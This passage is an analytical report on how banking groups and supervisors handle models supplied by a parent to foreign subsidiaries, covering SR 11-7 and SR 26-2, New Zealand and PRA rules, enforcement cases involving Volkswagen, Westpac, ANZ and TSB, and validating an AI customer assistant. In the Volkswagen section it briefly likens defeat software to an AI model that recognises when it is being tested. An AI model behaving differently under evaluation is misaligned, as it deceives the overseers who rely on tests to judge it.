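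The Federal Reserve later relaxed these demands for foreign banks. Since January 2021, SR 15-18 has covered only the largest American banking groups. Foreign banks' American holding companies in the next two size categories fall under a companion letter, SR 15-19, which sets lower expectations.

### New Zealand plans for separation

New Zealand's four largest banks are subsidiaries of Australian ones, so a failure in Sydney or Melbourne could stop most of the country's banking. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which supervises them, first issued an outsourcing policy in 2006 and tightened it in 2017. The policy applies to locally incorporated banks with more than NZ$10 billion of liabilities, excluding money owed to related companies. These banks must be able to keep providing basic services if their parent or another supplier fails. A bank that buys a function from its parent needs a plan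 for operating that function after a separation. Banks had five years to change their existing arrangements, which the Reserve Bank extended to six during the pandemic. The Reserve Bank later penalised foreign-owned banks over their capital models.

The New Zealand policy protects against a different loss from the one SR 11-7 addresses. After a separation from its parent, a bank must still be able to make payments, know its own financial position and give customers access to their money. It could meet that test by running a copy of the parent's scoring model on a local server, even if nobody at the bank understood how the model worked. A subsidiary that understood the model thoroughly could still lose access to it overnight if the model ran on the parent's computers.

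If the British subsidiary in the invented example were in New Zealand, it could probably run the scoring model alone for a year or two, until the model needed retraining. Keeping the customer assistant would be harder, because the parent holds the contract with the AI laboratory. The subsidiary would need its own right to the service, or enough staff to answer customers without it.

### Staff who defer to headquarters

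In Risk.net's *National supervisors put pressure on global risk models*, model managers at four cross-border banking groups said differing national demands made it harder to develop and manage models centrally. Supervisors disagreed about how large the local modelling team should be, and some also insisted on local governance. The banks wanted one framework that could serve as a global standard while satisfying each host.

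A bank can meet a host regulator's requirements on paper and still fail to satisfy its examiners. *Use of group IRB models in EU subsidiary and representativeness*, a discussion among practitioners published by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, describes a Canadian bank that extended several of its global models to its American subsidiary. (IRB, or "internal ratings-based", is the Basel II method that uses a bank's own credit models.) The group's development and validation teams led the assessment of whether the models suited the subsidiary. The American staff most involved were not very senior and often deferred to the group's experts. When regulators asked about the decisions, these staff could not defend them credibly, and the regulators doubted that senior managers in the United States had been sufficiently involved.

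The group's paperwork made things worse because it was a narrow assessment of fitness for use, far short of the full documentation and validation that SR 11-7, read on its own, called for.

This is an anecdote, and the contributor does not name the bank, give a date or include the regulators' side. Still, it is a plausible account of how effective challenge can break down without anyone acting in bad faith. The group's experts probably did know more about the models, and deferring to them would have been reasonable if the regulator had only wanted to know whether the models were good. But the regulator also wanted to know who in the United States had decided to use them, and why.

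### Britain accepts some models that hosts have approved

Under the PRA's *Overseas Models Approach*, in force since January 2022, a British group may use a host-approved model for a foreign subsidiary's loans in its consolidated capital calculation if it meets a list of conditions. The PRA, as home supervisor, has thus spared some groups from building a second model for the same loans.

The first caps overseas models at 7.5 percent of the group's credit risk-weighted assets and 7.5 percent of its total exposure value, which is roughly the amount it stands to lose before any weighting for risk. For a group with £400 billion of credit risk-weighted assets and £1,000 billion of exposures, the caps are £30 billion of risk-weighted assets and £75 billion of exposures. A foreign subsidiary with £70 billion of mortgages, weighted at 35 percent, has £24.5 billion of risk-weighted assets and is within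 both caps. One with £45 billion of credit card lending, weighted at 80 percent, has £36 billion of risk-weighted assets and exceeds the £30 billion cap. The caps apply to all the group's overseas models together, so two subsidiaries that would each qualify alone might not both qualify.

The model may cover only loans to consumers and small businesses, made by a subsidiary in a country whose regulation Britain treats as equivalent. The host regulator must have reviewed and approved the model, and the subsidiary must use it both for its local capital requirement and in its credit decisions. If the host regulator has imposed a minimum or an extra charge, the group must include it in its British figure.

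The PRA also requires senior managers in the subsidiary to have a general understanding of its rating systems and a "detailed comprehension" of the management reports about them. This standard is sensible because directors can learn to read a report on a default model's errors and ask why it has started to underestimate losses, even though few could rebuild the model. A similar requirement for AI models would depend on the quality of the reports, because a director can learn little about where a model fails from its average accuracy alone.

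The caps limit how far the PRA relies on other supervisors. A group with a fifth of its lending in one foreign country would still have to use British-standard models, or a standard formula, for much of that lending. For a small consumer lender abroad, the approach removes the need for a duplicate model that would have added little information about the risk.

### What local control costs

Suppose a group uses five credit models and operates in ten countries. It has five models to maintain if every subsidiary uses the group's, but fifty if each has its own, and SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Adapting the group's models locally does not always reduce this number, because the Federal Reserve wanted banks to list any variation that needs its own validation as a separate model.

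European supervisors worried about banks' ability to maintain and validate their credit models, and considered using a multi-year review to reduce the number, according to Risk.net's *Euro regulators may look to cull internal credit risk models*. Risk.net's *Pooled resources offer way to keep credit models afloat* described banks that faced more demands from supervisors while their own models saved them less capital than before. A banking group in that position is unlikely to pay for ten strong local teams.

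Thinly staffed teams tend to concentrate on producing documents. Dealers complained in Risk.net's *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks* of "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". Banks have an interest in saying so, but the complaint fits the incentives, because an examiner can more easily check that a validation report exists than whether its author understood the model.

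Separate models also give up pooled data, which can make their estimates less accurate. A subsidiary with 1,000 loans and a true default rate of 2.3 percent will typically misjudge that rate by about half a percentage point if it uses only one year of its own records. A group pool of 10,000 loans that default at 2 percent gives an estimate for this subsidiary that is typically off by only about a third of a point. If the subsidiary's true rate is 3 percent, the estimate from its own records is still off by about half a point, but the pooled estimate is off by a full point. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they do not in a recession. Requiring local models everywhere will make estimates worse in the countries that resemble the rest of the group.

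Separate models can also give the same borrower different ratings within one group. This happened at a Southeast Asian bank in the Oliver Wyman discussion, whose entities used different models. The entities had different financial data and credit bureau records, so each rating may have been reasonable given the local evidence. Even so, the bank was working to merge the models.

Some banks supervised by the European Central Bank rate large international companies with a group model, wherever the loan is booked, and smaller companies with a local one. This division is probably right, since a multinational's finances are much the same whichever subsidiary lends to it, while a local builder's prospects depend on the local economy. Another method is to keep a single model and add factors that affect the score only for a particular segment, such as one country's borrowers. The group keeps its pooled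 data, and the subsidiary gets a correction that, unlike a uniform overlay, can change how its customers rank against the rest.

Both arrangements cost less than a full set of local models, but the subsidiary still needs people who can recognise when the group's model does not fit. Three specialists might manage that for a scoring model with thirty inputs. They would struggle if they also had to answer for the group's fraud, liquidity and trading models, and for an assistant built outside the group.

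## Who was penalised when a parent's system failed abroad, 2015 to 2023

A host regulator can require a subsidiary to control its models, but it usually has no authority over the headquarters that supplies them. When a system from abroad breaks local rules, the regulator has to find someone within its reach to penalise. Four cases between 2015 and 2023, none involving modern AI, left a detailed public record of whom regulators penalised. Volkswagen sold American drivers cars whose engine software came from Germany. Two Australian-owned banks in New Zealand calculated their capital with models that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had not approved. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a platform that its Spanish parent's IT companies had built.

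In each case it matters who built the system, how much of it the local company could see, and how the fault was discovered. A company that could not have found the fault has a better excuse than one that never looked for it.

### Volkswagen's diesel software in the United States

Volkswagen's engineers in Germany began developing a new diesel engine for the American market in about 2006. They concluded that it could not both meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, and appeal to enough buyers. They instead used software that recognised official emissions tests, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If the readings fitted a test, the emissions controls worked in full. On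 the road the software cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

The subsidiary, Volkswagen Group of America, sold the cars and dealt with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a new model. The subsidiary's staff could have run the official test on every car without finding anything, because the engineers had designed the software to pass it. An AI model that can recognise a test poses the same problem.

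Michael Horn, the subsidiary's chief executive, told Congress in October 2015 that he had heard of a possible emissions problem in the spring of 2014 but had learned of the software only about two weeks before the public did. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and at least one person in the American operation had known for years. James Liang, an engineer, had helped design the software in Germany before moving to the United States in 2008 to help launch the cars.

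Researchers outside the company and the government exposed the difference between the cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars. The engineers drove three cars fitted with portable analysers in cities, on highways and up mountains. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the Air Resources Board's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

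The university published its results in May 2014, and the regulators asked Volkswagen to explain them. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled the cars for a software update. When Californian officials tested updated cars in 2015, the emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted what the software did, and the EPA made the matter public on 18 September.

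In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. In January 2017 the German parent agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The American authorities thus penalised both the company that designed the system and the one that sold it.

American courts also imprisoned two employees, Liang for 40 months and Oliver Schmidt for seven years. Schmidt had run the Michigan office that dealt with the regulators. By the summer of 2015 he was back at headquarters, where he helped plan answers that would hide the software from American officials. The FBI arrested him in Florida in January 2017, at the end of a holiday. Prosecutors charged five other Volkswagen managers at the same time, but they were in Germany, which does not extradite its own citizens to the United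 States.

Germany also acted, after the United States had. Its motor transport authority, which had approved many of Volkswagen's cars for sale in Europe, ordered a recall in October 2015. Prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and in 2025 a court there convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

### Westpac New Zealand's unapproved models

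Westpac New Zealand is a subsidiary of an Australian bank. From 2008 its host supervisor, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, allowed it to calculate its capital requirement with internal models if the Reserve Bank had approved each one. By 2017, 17 of the 35 models it was using were unapproved.

The public record does not establish that the models came from headquarters in Sydney. The interest.co.nz article *RBNZ orders independent review of Westpac NZ's capital modelling* explained that banks using this approach build their own models, but did not distinguish between a subsidiary and its parent. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* criticised the subsidiary's governance, processes and documentation and did not mention the parent's role. Westpac New Zealand (2017) pointed out that the decision applied only to itself,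 and not to its Australian parent or the parent's own New Zealand branch. The case is therefore good evidence of how a host regulator treats a subsidiary that loses track of its models, but weak evidence about imported models.

The subsidiary seems to have had access to the models, since it could name the ones at fault. They included models that estimated how much the bank would lose when a credit card customer or a large company defaulted, and how likely property developers and farmers were to default. In most of these cases since July 2014, the subsidiary had failed to ask the Reserve Bank before using a new version.

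The bank had also made two small errors since 2008. It had put its loans to local councils in the wrong category, which understated its risk-weighted assets by NZ$11 million, and it had left out a standard multiplier on some securities, which understated them by NZ$33 million. But Westpac estimated that the unapproved model changes had increased its risk-weighted assets by more than NZ$1 billion, which at the minimum ratio of 8 percent means at least NZ$80 million more capital. The Reserve Bank accepted that Westpac had not set out to reduce its capital.

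Westpac began disclosing the breaches itself in September 2016. The Reserve Bank then required it to commission an independent review, which found a further 21 unapproved models, out of 32, that the bank had used since 2008.

From 31 December 2017 the Reserve Bank raised all of the subsidiary's minimum capital ratios by two percentage points, which took the minimum for total capital from 8 to 10 percent. Westpac also promised to keep that ratio above 15.1 percent until it had fixed the problems. The ratio was already 16.1 percent, so the bank did not have to raise new capital, but it had only one point to spare. The more serious threat was that it could lose permission to use internal models if it did not satisfy the Reserve Bank within 18 months. The NZ Herald reported that internal models gave the four large Australian-owned banks an advantage, and that ANZ needed only slightly more than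 half as much capital as New Zealand-owned Kiwibank for each $100 of mortgage lending.

Westpac kept its permission to use its own credit models. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process*, Westpac had improved its processes, governance and staffing and applied for approval of a new set of models. The Reserve Bank lifted the two extra percentage points of required capital from 31 December 2019, though Westpac still had some conditions to meet.

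### The model that ANZ's parent retired

ANZ New Zealand, the country's largest bank, used an internal model under its licence to calculate its capital for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems. In its half-year accounts, ANZ Bank New Zealand (2019) disclosed that its Australian parent had done the calculation and that the subsidiary had not verified it.

The parent last ran the approved model in September 2014 and then retired it, leaving the subsidiary without a model of its operational risk. From December 2014 the parent took the final result and adjusted it each year for the growth of the New Zealand business. If the last run had given a figure of 400 and the business then grew by 5 percent, the new figure would have been 420, regardless of any change in the bank's exposure to fraud.

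Meanwhile the parent was developing a replacement model for the whole group. The home supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), approved it in September 2015. The Reserve Bank, the host supervisor, did not receive an application until June 2016, and it suspended approvals of capital models that year. The group therefore had a model that satisfied the home supervisor but that the host had never approved. The Basel Committee's 2003 principles were meant to make this situation rare.

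The subsidiary's directors were supposed to catch this. New Zealand's supervisors historically did not inspect banks on site for compliance. They relied instead on directors, who signed a statement at least twice a year that they believed, after due enquiry, that their bank had met all the conditions of its licence and had adequate systems for controlling its risks. ANZ's directors signed at least eight times between the model's retirement and the discovery that it was missing. The board did not uncover the problem, although four of its seven directors in 2019 were independent, including the chairman, former prime minister John Key, and the parent's chief executive and finance chief were also members, according to Vaughan, a journalist at interest.co.nz.

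The fault came to light because the Reserve Bank had encouraged ANZ to review its attestations. ANZ found it in April 2019 and reported it on 8 April. In *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance*, ANZ called the error "isolated" and said it had not affected customers or the bank's operation.

The Reserve Bank also required an outside review, which the accounting firm Deloitte carried out. Deloitte's *Section 95* traced the original breach to staff who did not follow the expected confirmation procedure and to unclear roles in the risk teams. People then believed that the Reserve Bank had approved the new method. They accepted verbal assurances and did not question what they had inherited. The bank had no compliance plan, meaning a list of each obligation with the checks and evidence needed to show it had been met, so its auditors had little to test against. Annual audits of the licence conditions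 missed the breach, as did a 2018 internal audit of the capital model rules themselves.

The directors' process had a similar weakness. In places it relied on negative assurance, in which managers report that nothing has come to their attention. Managers can truthfully sign such a statement if nobody has looked for missing approvals. Deloitte found no evidence of intent to deceive, but it found that the board relied too heavily on trust in key individuals. It also noted that ANZ missed two prompts in 2017, when the Reserve Bank wrote to it about its attestations and when the review of Westpac's unapproved models became public. Either might have led ANZ to check its own models.

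The error was not isolated. Deloitte's second report, in 2020, found that 17 of the 33 credit models ANZ used for business lending were unapproved, according to the NZ Herald. These breaches dated from before 2013. Deloitte also reported that global committees, which included representatives of the New Zealand bank, decided on changes to the group's models. The committees' documents did not specify that the New Zealand bank could reject a change affecting its own loans, so its representatives would have needed unusual confidence to stop a change that everyone else wanted. Some group policies set out only the Australian regulator's requirements.

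The Reserve Bank of New Zealand penalised ANZ's local subsidiary. In *Reserve Bank censures ANZ*, it announced that it had revoked the bank's permission to model operational risk and put it on a standard formula. The bank's capital requirement for that risk rose by NZ$277 million, about 60 percent, to NZ$760 million. That was a small part of its NZ$12.46 billion of total capital. The increase does not measure how far the old figure had fallen short, since a standard formula can give a higher number than a sound model would.

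Vaughan reported that directors could face up to three years in prison under New Zealand law for a false or misleading disclosure statement. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand announced no penalty against any director when it revoked the permission. It responded to the second Deloitte report in *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020), saying that ANZ had been forthcoming and would resolve the matter. ANZ's chief executive left in June 2019, but over his expenses.

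The penalty on the subsidiary led to a change at the parent. ANZ reported that it had put in controls to stop the parent from retiring an approved model without the necessary approvals. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2022) later found that the bank had appropriately addressed the main recommendations on directors' attestations.

### TSB's new platform

When the Spanish bank Sabadell made its offer for TSB in 2015, TSB was still running on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. Sabadell had moved several Spanish banks onto its platform, Proteo, and expected to save money by moving TSB as well. In December 2015 TSB committed to a new British version of Proteo.

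Two of Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, designed, built and ran TSB's new IT platform. SABIS relied on 85 outside suppliers, 11 of which provided services critical or important to the bank. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) on TSB, SABIS had no experience of managing services from a large number of British subcontractors.

TSB could see a good deal of the project through its own risk and audit teams and more than 40 reports by outside consultants. But it had no contracts with the 85 suppliers and depended on SABIS to oversee them. In October 2017 a risk report to TSB's board warned that the bank still could not understand its exposure to everything SABIS would provide. SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not see enough of the risks the suppliers posed. In February 2018, two months before the move, SABIS's method for managing suppliers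 was still incomplete and did not comply with TSB's policy.

TSB first set a target date of November 2017, which it later admitted it had based on "very little information". In September 2017 the bank postponed the move and, before finishing a new plan, announced that it would happen in early 2018. The new plan also fell behind, and the bank departed from its own testing rules to meet the new date.

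One of those departures, which proved expensive, was to test only one of the platform's two data centres. The two were meant to run at the same time, so that customers would still have a service if one failed, and TSB had planned to test them running together. SABIS proposed the change. TSB's IT staff did not consider it a risk and agreed informally, without recording the decision or telling the board.

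#### The readiness letter

In early April 2018 TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would meet the agreed service standards. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015. SABIS replied on 5 April. It had asked its four most critical suppliers for confirmation only the day before. Three had said they were ready, and SABIS was still waiting for the fourth but expected no difficulty. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS was "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern.

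The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds formal notice and so give up the option of running a copy of the Lloyds system. Most of the confirmations listed tasks or tests that the suppliers had not yet completed. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), which set out the case against Abarca, described the letters as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". TSB treated what SABIS and its suppliers hoped would be true on the day as evidence of work already done.

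Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board never received the letter. Its main decision paper was 972 pages long and covered SABIS's readiness in one paragraph from Abarca. On 18 April the board approved the final steps towards the move.

TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, and it was practically irreversible. The customers' data transferred correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking and branch technology failed almost at once, causing problems at all 550 branches. Errors in how the two data centres worked together broke customers' online sessions, a fault that the cancelled test might have caught. The failure was obvious because it affected 1.9 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December and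 paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

#### Why the regulator called the reliance undue

In December 2022 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat their customers, fined TSB £48.65 million. The Bank of England announced that the FCA's share was £29.75 million and the PRA's £18.9 million. TSB received a 30 percent discount on both fines because it had settled.

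The PRA held that TSB had failed to use due skill, care and diligence because it placed "undue reliance" on SABIS as a company in the same group, and so supervised it too lightly for a project of such importance and scale. The PRA accepted that TSB and SABIS largely shared the same commercial interests, but held that TSB still had to assess whether SABIS had the ability, capacity, resources and organisation for the work.

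TSB also had to repeat that assessment when the evidence changed. It had moved some services to the new platform early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and they had suffered outages and slow recoveries. TSB was reassured by the expectation that the platform would mature by the main move, and it did not formally reassess SABIS.

The PRA also held that a good contract was not enough. TSB's agreements with SABIS had taken real effort to negotiate, but the bank's oversight in practice had to match the intent of the contracts.

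The British regulators did not fine SABIS because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* explains, they had no power to take enforcement action against it. They fined TSB, the firm they regulated, for failing to manage its supplier, an approach the law firm described as their usual formula.

#### The fine on the chief information officer

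Since 2016 British banks have had to assign important responsibilities to named senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to see that their part of the bank follows the rules. Abarca's responsibilities included the relationship with SABIS. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620.

The PRA started from his income in the last tax year before the move, £777,357, and took 15 percent of it to reflect the seriousness of the breach. It reduced the resulting £116,600 by 30 percent because he settled. It made no finding that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

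The PRA criticised Abarca only for failing to do things he could have done from London. He could have asked SABIS whether it had questioned its suppliers' assurances, requested a new letter once the tests were finished, or reassessed SABIS after the early outages. None of these required him to understand the platform's code, and the PRA did not fine him for failing to find the faults himself. A month after fining him, it published principles that set conditions for a bank to rely on its parent's validation of a model.

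### Only one parent paid directly

| Case | Who built or ran the system | Who found the fault | Whom the host country penalised | What the home country did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The parent | Outside researchers | Parent, subsidiary and two employees | Fined the parent; convicted four former staff |
| Westpac New Zealand | Not established | The subsidiary, then an independent reviewer | The subsidiary | No known action over these models |
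| ANZ New Zealand | The parent | The subsidiary, in a review the host had encouraged | The subsidiary | No known action over the retired model |
| TSB | The parent's IT companies | Customers | The subsidiary and its chief information officer | No known penalty |

In all three banking cases the host country penalised only the local side. The parents still bore much of the cost, since a fine or a higher capital requirement makes a wholly owned subsidiary less valuable. But losing money through a subsidiary does not make a parent answer to the host for its own conduct, and neither New Zealand nor Britain publicly examined whether anyone in Melbourne or Spain had broken a rule.

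Volkswagen's case differed from the banks' partly in law and partly in leverage. Volkswagen's headquarters had made the cars and deceived American officials about them, which were offences under American law wherever the engineers worked. The regulators could also stop it from selling the next year's diesels. A bank supervisor licenses the local company, so it naturally targets that company. The New Zealand and British authorities did not find that a parent had lied to them, so they had less reason to look beyond the subsidiary.

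Home supervisors did little in public. APRA raised the operational-risk capital requirements of ANZ and Westpac by A$500 million each in July 2019, but for governance weaknesses that the groups had reported in their self-assessments. APRA's approval of ANZ's new model in 2015 may have made the New Zealand breach easier to miss, because people at headquarters could truthfully say that a supervisor had approved the model. Neither the European Central Bank nor the Bank of Spain appears to have penalised Sabadell over TSB's IT migration.

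Individuals were also treated unevenly. ANZ's directors signed inaccurate statements for more than four years and were neither fined nor imprisoned, while TSB's chief information officer signed one and was fined about a tenth of a year's income. This is probably partly because a whole board shared responsibility in New Zealand, and Deloitte found that accountability below the board was diffuse, whereas in Britain one named person had accepted responsibility for one supplier. The harm also differed, since ANZ's customers did not notice the failure.

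Fining a local manager who had no power over the parent can be unfair. It can also encourage managers to collect more letters like the one from SABIS. Both objections are weaker in Abarca's case, because the PRA punished him for accepting the letter without questioning it. They would be stronger if the fined manager had asked the right questions and been ignored by headquarters, but none of the four cases involved such a manager.

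The four cases also do not show how often a parent's systems fail abroad, because they include only failures that came to light and ended in a penalty. A subsidiary that quietly rejects a bad model leaves no enforcement record. The New Zealand cases do not show that foreign ownership caused the breaches. The other two large Australian-owned banks, BNZ and ASB, also breached capital rules, interest.co.nz reported, but the four Australian-owned banks were the only ones allowed to use internal models, so there was no comparable locally owned bank. Distant parents, complicated models or a supervisor that rarely checked may have caused the breaches.

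The only parent that a host country punished directly had committed a crime. If a parent built an AI model in good faith and it worked badly abroad, the case would be much more like the banking cases, where the parent's own carelessness went unpunished.

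## When a subsidiary may rely on its parent's validation, 2023 to 2026

SS1/23, the principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published in May 2023, sets the conditions under which a subsidiary may use its parent's validation of a model. The principles took effect on 17 May 2024. The draft was unclear about whether a subsidiary could use its group's reviews. Banks asked about this during the consultation, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), and the PRA added an answer to the final text.

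A subsidiary that uses a model its parent developed may "leverage the outcome" of the parent's validation if it meets three conditions. It must demonstrate that the parent manages, develops and validates models to standards in line with the PRA's. It must verify that the data and assumptions behind the model are relevant to its own use. It must also make sure the validation was rigorous enough for the model's importance to the subsidiary considered on its own.

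### Judging the parent's standards

The PRA expects a bank to list its models and rank them by importance and complexity. At least one senior manager must answer for the whole framework. Validators must be independent of the people who build and own the models, and able to take their concerns to the board. The bank also needs procedures for correcting or restricting a model that underperforms. To show that its parent does all this, a subsidiary would need the parent's policies, some validation reports and the findings of its internal auditors.

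In the invented example, the British subsidiary would be assessing the bank that owns it and appoints its directors. That is awkward, but it has to assess the framework only once unless the parent changes it. If the group supplies twelve models, the subsidiary can prepare one file on the parent's standards and a shorter one on each model.

The PRA gives the subsidiary no right to see the parent's documents, but the subsidiary has to produce the proof needed to rely on the parent's validation. If the parent withholds the documents, the subsidiary must validate the model itself or treat its use as an exception. For an important model, the PRA expects an exception to be temporary and to have senior managers' support.

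### Checking that the model fits British borrowers

Suppose the American scoring model counts student debt like any other debt. American graduates often owe fixed monthly payments and damage their credit records if they miss them. Most British graduates repay through payroll, as a percentage of what they earn above a threshold. The model might therefore refuse British applicants because of a debt that seldom strains their finances. A validator who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong with it. Someone in London is more likely to notice that British student loans work differently.

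The parent's accuracy figures may not reveal the problem either. Developers commonly keep part of their data out of training and test the finished model on it. If the American bank trains its model on 900,000 loans and tests it on another 100,000, all one million are American. When both parts come from the same unrepresentative sample, the test may not detect that the model works badly on other people. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned about this in its slides for a meeting with banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025).

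The PRA also doubted some of the explanations that a parent might send with a machine-learning model. Several popular methods for estimating how much each input contributes to the result assume that the inputs are unrelated, but income and loan size, for example, are usually related. The PRA found that the methods can then rank unimportant inputs above important ones. A chart in which student debt had little effect on the score would therefore be weak evidence that it really had little effect.

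If the development data do not represent a bank's customers, the PRA expects the bank to assess the effect, warn the model's users and account for the extra uncertainty when ranking the model. An imported model may therefore rank as riskier in London than at headquarters, even though the software is identical.

### Rigour for the subsidiary alone

Validators review important models more deeply and more often than minor ones. Suppose the scoring model covers £4 billion of British loans, which is 1 percent of the group's lending but half of the subsidiary's. Headquarters might reasonably review the British use of the model every three years, while the subsidiary reviews its main models every year. In every three-year period, the subsidiary could ask its parent for the two missing reviews or carry them out itself.

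In the argument over whether operational risk capital should be 8 or 14, the 14 also came from measuring the subsidiary alone, but that was required only if the host regulator called the subsidiary "significant". The PRA's condition has no such threshold, so it applies to any subsidiary that SS1/23 covers.

Headquarters can also underestimate a model's importance by looking at one country at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority pointed out that a bank may use the same AI technique in several countries, where each use looks minor but the total does not. If ten subsidiaries each use the scoring model for £4 billion of loans, it covers a tenth of the group's lending, and one error could affect all ten.

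A subsidiary that meets every condition for relying on its parent's validation is still responsible for the model. The PRA expects the subsidiary's board to question the results of the most important models and to understand the circumstances in which they perform acceptably. ANZ New Zealand's directors could not have done that for one model, because they did not know the bank's parent had retired it.

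### Banks outside the British rule

The PRA first proposed to apply its principles to every bank it regulates. In 2023 it limited them, for the time being, to banks with permission to calculate their capital with their own models, because it had not finished defining a simpler regime for smaller firms. That left out subsidiaries that use the standard formula for capital, even if they decide every loan with their parent's AI. The PRA still expects them to manage the risk, and its statement on outsourcing still applies, but they have no specific conditions to meet before relying on their parents. These subsidiaries tend to be smaller and have fewer validators, so they probably rely on their parents most.

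The principles cover banks incorporated in Britain but not the British branches of foreign banks. If the American bank in the example lent to Londoners through a branch, the group would not need to meet the three conditions.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a British bank to apply the principles in its overseas subsidiaries and branches, alongside any local rules. The American subsidiary of a British bank therefore has to meet British standards that American supervisors do not set for its competitors.

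### The American guidance of April 2026

In the rest of the example, the British subsidiary has an approved capital model, so SS1/23 applies to it. Its American parent works under SR 26-2, the non-binding guidance that replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the two other agencies that issued it can still act if poor model management breaks the law or is an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have unusually many or complex models, or do business beyond ordinary community banking.

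The agencies kept much of SR 11-7, including effective challenge. But several of their choices make it harder for a British subsidiary to show that a parent following American guidance meets British expectations:

- The American agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is, and do not prescribe where validators sit in the organisation. The PRA expects a bank with an approved capital model to have separate reporting lines for validators and developers.
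- Under SR 26-2 a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than record it and watch for changes. An American parent might put the British use of its scoring model in that category, since it affects 1 percent of the group's lending.
- The American agencies accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it, with limits or closer monitoring. The PRA would treat this as an exception that needs formal handling if the model is important.

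The American bank uses the same scoring model in its main market, so it has good reason to examine the design properly. If it also keeps its validators separate from its developers, the British subsidiary could still rely on that examination and add its own review of British data and results.

SR 26-2 does not mention models that come from a parent company. The closest passage covers outside vendors, whose models a bank should understand and monitor using its own results. A Spanish bank's subsidiary in Texas could treat its parent as a vendor or as an in-house developer, and American supervisors would not criticise it for that choice alone.

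### Can the British subsidiary rely on American validation of the assistant?

British and American supervisors define a model differently, and the customer assistant meets only the British definition. The American agencies define a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates". They also exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly.

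The Prudential Regulation Authority chose a wider definition of a model than SR 11-7's so that it would include AI with qualitative output, such as systems that recommend products to customers. British banks seem to read it as covering generative AI too. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from June, members of the Bank of England's forum with industry reported that firms often class generative AI systems as high risk under frameworks such as SS1/23. The British subsidiary may therefore have to give its most thorough validation to a system that its parent does not count as a model.

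The subsidiary can arguably still rely on its parent. The PRA's condition concerns the framework the parent has implemented, and an American bank is free to do more than its supervisors expect. The American agencies want banks to decide on suitable controls for tools that SR 26-2 does not cover. A bank with subsidiaries in many countries may find it cheaper to adopt the strictest country's standard everywhere than to run several. If the parent lists the assistant as a model, ranks it, and has independent staff test it to a standard like the PRA's, the subsidiary can cite that work as it would for the scoring model.

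The case against letting a subsidiary rely on its parent's validation is that, in practice, the parent may have approved the model without validating it. Risk.net's 2026 survey of 44 banks, the basis of *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*, found that banks were building their controls for generative AI in parallel to model risk management. Most had an AI governance committee, but responsibility was fragmented, and a third kept no logs for generative AI models. A committee can approve an assistant after reviewing its legal, privacy and security risks, even if nobody independent has graded its answers. The subsidiary would then have its parent's approval but no validation to cite, and without logs it would struggle to assess past conversations.

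The PRA cannot rely on an approval from the home supervisor either, though it sometimes could for a capital model under the Basel Committee's 2003 principles. No equivalent approval exists for the assistant because American supervisors have no model guidance against which to judge it.

It is also doubtful that the parent "developed" the assistant, since the laboratory trained the underlying model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has separate expectations for models from outside vendors. A bank should satisfy itself that the vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate and monitor its own use of the model. The PRA accepts that vendors need not disclose proprietary information.

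The subsidiary can sensibly treat the assistant as two parts, applying the conditions for parents to the instructions, documents and software that the American bank added, and the conditions for vendors to the underlying model. The vendor conditions will be harder to meet. A laboratory tests a frontier model for general abilities and dangers, not to a bank's validation standards, and neither bank can examine enough of the training data to know how well it covers British financial products.

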